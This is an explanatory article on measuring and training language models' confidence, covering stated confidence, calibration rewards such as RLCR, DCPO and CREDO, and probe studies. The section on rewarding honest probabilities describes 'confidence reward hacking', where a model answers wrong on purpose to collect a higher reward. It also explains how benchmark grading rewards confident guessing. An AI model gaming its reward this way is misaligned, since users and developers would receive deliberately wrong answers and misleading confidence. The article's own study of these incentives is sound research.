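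5. Test the correction on the other 200 questions, and look separately at the answers with the highest confidence. If 100 of them have a corrected confidence near 0.9, the test can measure their true accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. Getting within 3 points takes about 400 such answers. Even if 60 unanimous answers are all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.
6. Choose a cut-off according to what a mistake costs. If a wrong answer costs nine times as much as having a person check one, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below about 89%.
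7. Keep marking a small random sample of answers, including confident ones, and fit the correction again after any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of questions people ask.

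## Can a model be trained to say how likely it is to be right?

A developer can also ask the model to write down its chance of being right. This stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens, whereas measuring agreement takes several complete answers. It is most useful with commercial models, because the companies that run them often don't return token probabilities.

Token probabilities are not always available, according to posts on developer forums. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer writes that OpenAI's reasoning models have not provided them since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that requests to the GPT-5 series can fail with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got token probabilities from both models by switching reasoning off, but not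 when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. On Google's forum, *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a similar error with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. Access can change with each release, so developers need to test the model they plan to use. Even when token probabilities are available, they may be of little use after a reasoning trace, which tends to push the answer token's probability close to 1.

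### Stated confidence in recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six commercial models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial and insurance documents. Each model searched the documents and answered each question three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. When the collection also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence. The confidence was 80 or higher in 120 of these (72%) and below 50 in only 15.

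The 72% depends heavily on the grading. Sánchez's grading program marked some right answers as wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring left fewer wrong answers, and the share of them with a confidence of 80 or higher fell to about 50%.

Neither percentage shows whether the confidence is useful, because right answers may have had high confidence too. Sánchez gives the full breakdown for two of the models, under the original grading. The table shows how many answers were right at each level of confidence:

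| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 of 6 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 80–89 | 17 of 26 | 1 of 3 |
| 90–100 | 72 of 81 | 96 of 118 |

If answers in the same row count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence rarely fell below 90, so it was almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

Stated confidence also varied little from item to item in another test. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. Each model's average confidence was between 62 and 88, with a standard deviation of 5 to 13 points. Higher confidence went with more correct matches only for Fable 5, and the correlation was weak (0.12). The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and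 GPT-4o, and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.

The test uses only three texts, so the correlations are weak evidence about other tasks. The texts are also deliberately misleading, because the youngest author wrote the most formal answer. A model that was slightly more confident about a text it always misjudged would have a negative correlation on this test, even if its confidence helped predict whether it was right on other tasks.

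GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence doesn't help predict which answers are right. Given the texts without any background, it was right 63% of the time and its average confidence was 64, but its confidence didn't indicate which matches were right. On Sánchez's questions, its average confidence was about 98. Its stated confidence therefore differed between kinds of task, but was of little use for predicting whether an individual answer was right.

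*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) found more useful information in the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models rated their chance of success on trivia, mathematics and logic questions before answering and again after seeing their answer. The later ratings had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.79, but their calibration error ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, so they were more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities.

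Seeing the answer usually helped. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, it raised the AUROC from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79. But on logic puzzles, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and its calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and the results changed little. Confidence was much less reliable on new questions about local events reported in Marathi news, which suggests that unfamiliar facts caused more trouble than the language.

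### Why grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to state falsehoods confidently after post-training because developers optimize them to do well on such tests.

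Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. Kalai and colleagues say that adding a few special tests for false statements won't solve this problem, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

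One solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. In the version that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, take from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points for a chosen threshold *t*. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

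$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The guessing model's score falls to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the cautious model keeps its 60 points.

The right confidence threshold depends on the use, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. If the model states its confidence, each user can choose a threshold afterwards. Training then has to reward the model for stating its confidence honestly.

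### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2025 and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. With *a* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated probability, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

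$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*, the model's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27, and stating 1 earns 0.20. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

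The first term is essential. With the squared error alone, an honest statement of 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0, so the model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found it in training on practical datasets. They also show that the two terms need the right balance. If the squared error counts double, an honest model expects

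$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This expected reward is negative whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%, so on hard questions it would get a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose. The reward avoids this incentive only if the squared error has a weight of at most 1, the weight RLCR uses.

RLCR's reward is also an average of the threshold scores. Suppose a program draws *t* at random, with values near 0 more likely than values near 1 (a density of $2(1-t)$), and counts the model as answering only if *q* is above *t*. Averaging the points for a right answer and a wrong answer gives

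$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

RLCR uses these two rewards. The model is like someone taking the quiz without knowing the threshold, so its best strategy is to report its true chance of being right.

### Does accuracy suffer?

In theory, nothing in this reward favours a less accurate model. In practice, accuracy often falls a little. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems, either with a reward for correctness alone or with RLCR. They then tested the models on mathematics and on other tasks, such as factual questions:

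| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 47.6% | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2% | 51.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
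| Llama-8B (distilled), other tasks | 40.5% | 42.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Models trained with RLCR scored 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on mathematics than those trained with the correctness reward, but two of the three scored higher on the other tasks. Calibration improved in every case, although calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.29 are still large. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and lowers the reward if that confidence is high when the answer is wrong. This reduced the loss on mathematics to 0.3 to 2.8 points.

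The formula suggests one possible reason for the loss. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. If the model states 0.1 on a hard question, that difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly toward solving that question. The algorithm in these studies rescales rewards among responses to the same question, which should offset part of this effect.

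Ma, Wen and colleagues propose another reason in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Suppose a model solves a question in 60% of its attempts, with an average confidence of 0.8, and tends to be more confident when it is right. It could lower that average by stating less confidence in the same solutions, or by writing fewer of the solutions it is confident about, which would lower its accuracy because those are more often right. Ma, Wen and colleagues prove that, for an overconfident model of this kind, the change that improves calibration fastest also lowers accuracy. Their proof is about individual training steps, so it doesn't contradict the result that RLCR's reward is highest for an accurate and calibrated model.

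### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues' solution, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards each part of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens earn a reward for correctness, and only the tokens that state the confidence earn a reward for calibration. Training the model to lower an exaggerated confidence therefore no longer directly penalizes the reasoning and answer that came before it.

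DCPO also changes the target for the model's confidence, combining the result of a single attempt with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question, because a single result is a noisy estimate of the chance of success. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its average accuracy was as high as with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

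DCPO penalizes a stated confidence by its distance from the target, not the squared distance, so it can reward overstated confidence, as in the earlier forecasting example. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its attempts, can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Always stating 0.8 gives an average distance of 0.20, less than the 0.24 from always stating the true 0.6. With a squared penalty, the best confidence to state would be 0.6.

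Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, use a squared penalty and stop asking the model to write a number. They observed that written confidences settle on a few common values, even after RLCR or DCPO training, so many right and wrong answers have exactly the same confidence. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary for this purpose. With scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ for the two tokens at the end of the response, the confidence is

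$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This is the first token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. A score gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Because *c* can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the network's weights, the training algorithm can calculate directly how to adjust the weights. If the model instead writes its confidence as a number, the algorithm has to sample different numbers and compare their rewards.

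CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as correct ones with low confidence. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on mathematics and programming. But reading this confidence requires token probabilities, so customers of a commercial service could use it only if the provider calculated it for them.

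Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, still have the model write its confidence as a number, but they prepare the model before reinforcement learning. In three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, so it rarely reinforces low ones.

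Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. The squared-error reward is much higher on average for 0.3. However, the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model writes it, and the push towards 0.3 is 25 times weaker here than if the model wrote both numbers equally often.

Their preparation stage, CalibSFT, collects 50 responses to each question. Each response gets a new confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, this is again 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses at each level of confidence. The model learns confidence from all of these responses, but it learns reasoning only from those with right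 answers, so it doesn't imitate mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved the calibration and AUROC of five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, and accuracy was comparable.

Wang and colleagues also found that RLCR alone lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error without raising its AUROC. But in Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, the same model's AUROC was 0.76 after RLCR and 0.66 after training for correctness alone. The studies used different training problems and tests, so whether RLCR raises AUROC may depend on the setup. Most of the evidence for each newer method comes from the researchers who proposed it.

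### What does the training teach?

A model could learn to predict its own accuracy by recognizing when it is likely to be wrong, or by using the spread of its answers as a substitute. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, a preprint by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), tested this with ten open-weight models. The researchers trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would assign to the right option. They read this prediction from a probe instead of having the model state its confidence in writing.

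The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a reasoning trace. The answer distribution is then simply the probabilities of the options, which the researchers could calculate exactly. With *M* options, they measured its concentration as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Concentration is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option is right. But the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gives the right option, is 0.97 if the 0.97 option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

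Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics not in the training set. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure used confidence the models wrote as numbers and the second used a probe, but the probe's predictions were clearly informative.

On new medical topics, however, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. A lower prediction would require the model to detect that its answer was worse than a random guess.

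On arithmetic the result was the opposite, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for concentration. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions because their difficulty lay between levels the model had seen, while the medical and science tests covered separate subjects, such as ophthalmology and philosophy.

Yax and colleagues then tested every model on all the datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine questions they tracked concentration. Models trained on science or medicine tracked concentration on all the datasets, including arithmetic. A model therefore tracks accuracy on arithmetic questions only if it has trained on similar ones.

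The same pattern appeared across individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction tended to match concentration rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 over about 38,600 test questions, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Models also learned to track concentration early in training and accuracy later.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the two signals come from different sources. A network can compute how concentrated its answers are on any question, so this ability transfers easily. To predict accuracy more closely, it has to learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, much as an outside observer could from its past results. When the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network, the probe still tracked concentration but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

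### What this means for catching confident errors

If the result holds more widely, training a model to predict its accuracy won't reliably expose confident errors on unfamiliar questions. For example, a model might give the same medical misconception on every run because its training text repeats it. If the topic is far from those covered in its confidence training, the model would probably report high confidence because its answers agree. The training would still save computation, since the model could estimate the spread of its answers without repeated sampling, but it would add little information about whether the shared answer is right.

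The same training can help much more on questions similar to the training data, because the model can learn which kinds of question it often gets wrong. A hospital would therefore need to include marked questions from its own specialties. General mathematics problems with known answers are much easier to collect, but they would probably teach the model little about its medical mistakes.

Lee and Lee's results are consistent with this. They trained a separate confidence estimator on mathematics for two models that had learned from the correctness reward. Its AUROC was 0.72 and 0.83 on mathematics, but only 0.51 and 0.57 on other tasks. With RLCR, the AUROC also fell for all three models, from 0.58–0.80 on mathematics to 0.54–0.66 on other tasks.

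A trained model may be able to do better than Yax and colleagues' did. Their models were small and predicted their accuracy before answering. Models trained with RLCR and its successors state their confidence after a full reasoning trace, which may contain a failed check or a contradiction. The probes in *Too Consistent to Detect*, applied after a model had answered, detected some repeated errors even on a dataset they had not been trained on, so some information beyond agreement can transfer.

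A high overall AUROC doesn't show whether the newer methods use such information, because the score could come mostly from questions where the sampled answers disagree. A direct test would use only questions where all sampled answers agree, on topics far from the training data, and check whether the stated confidence is lower when the shared answer is wrong.
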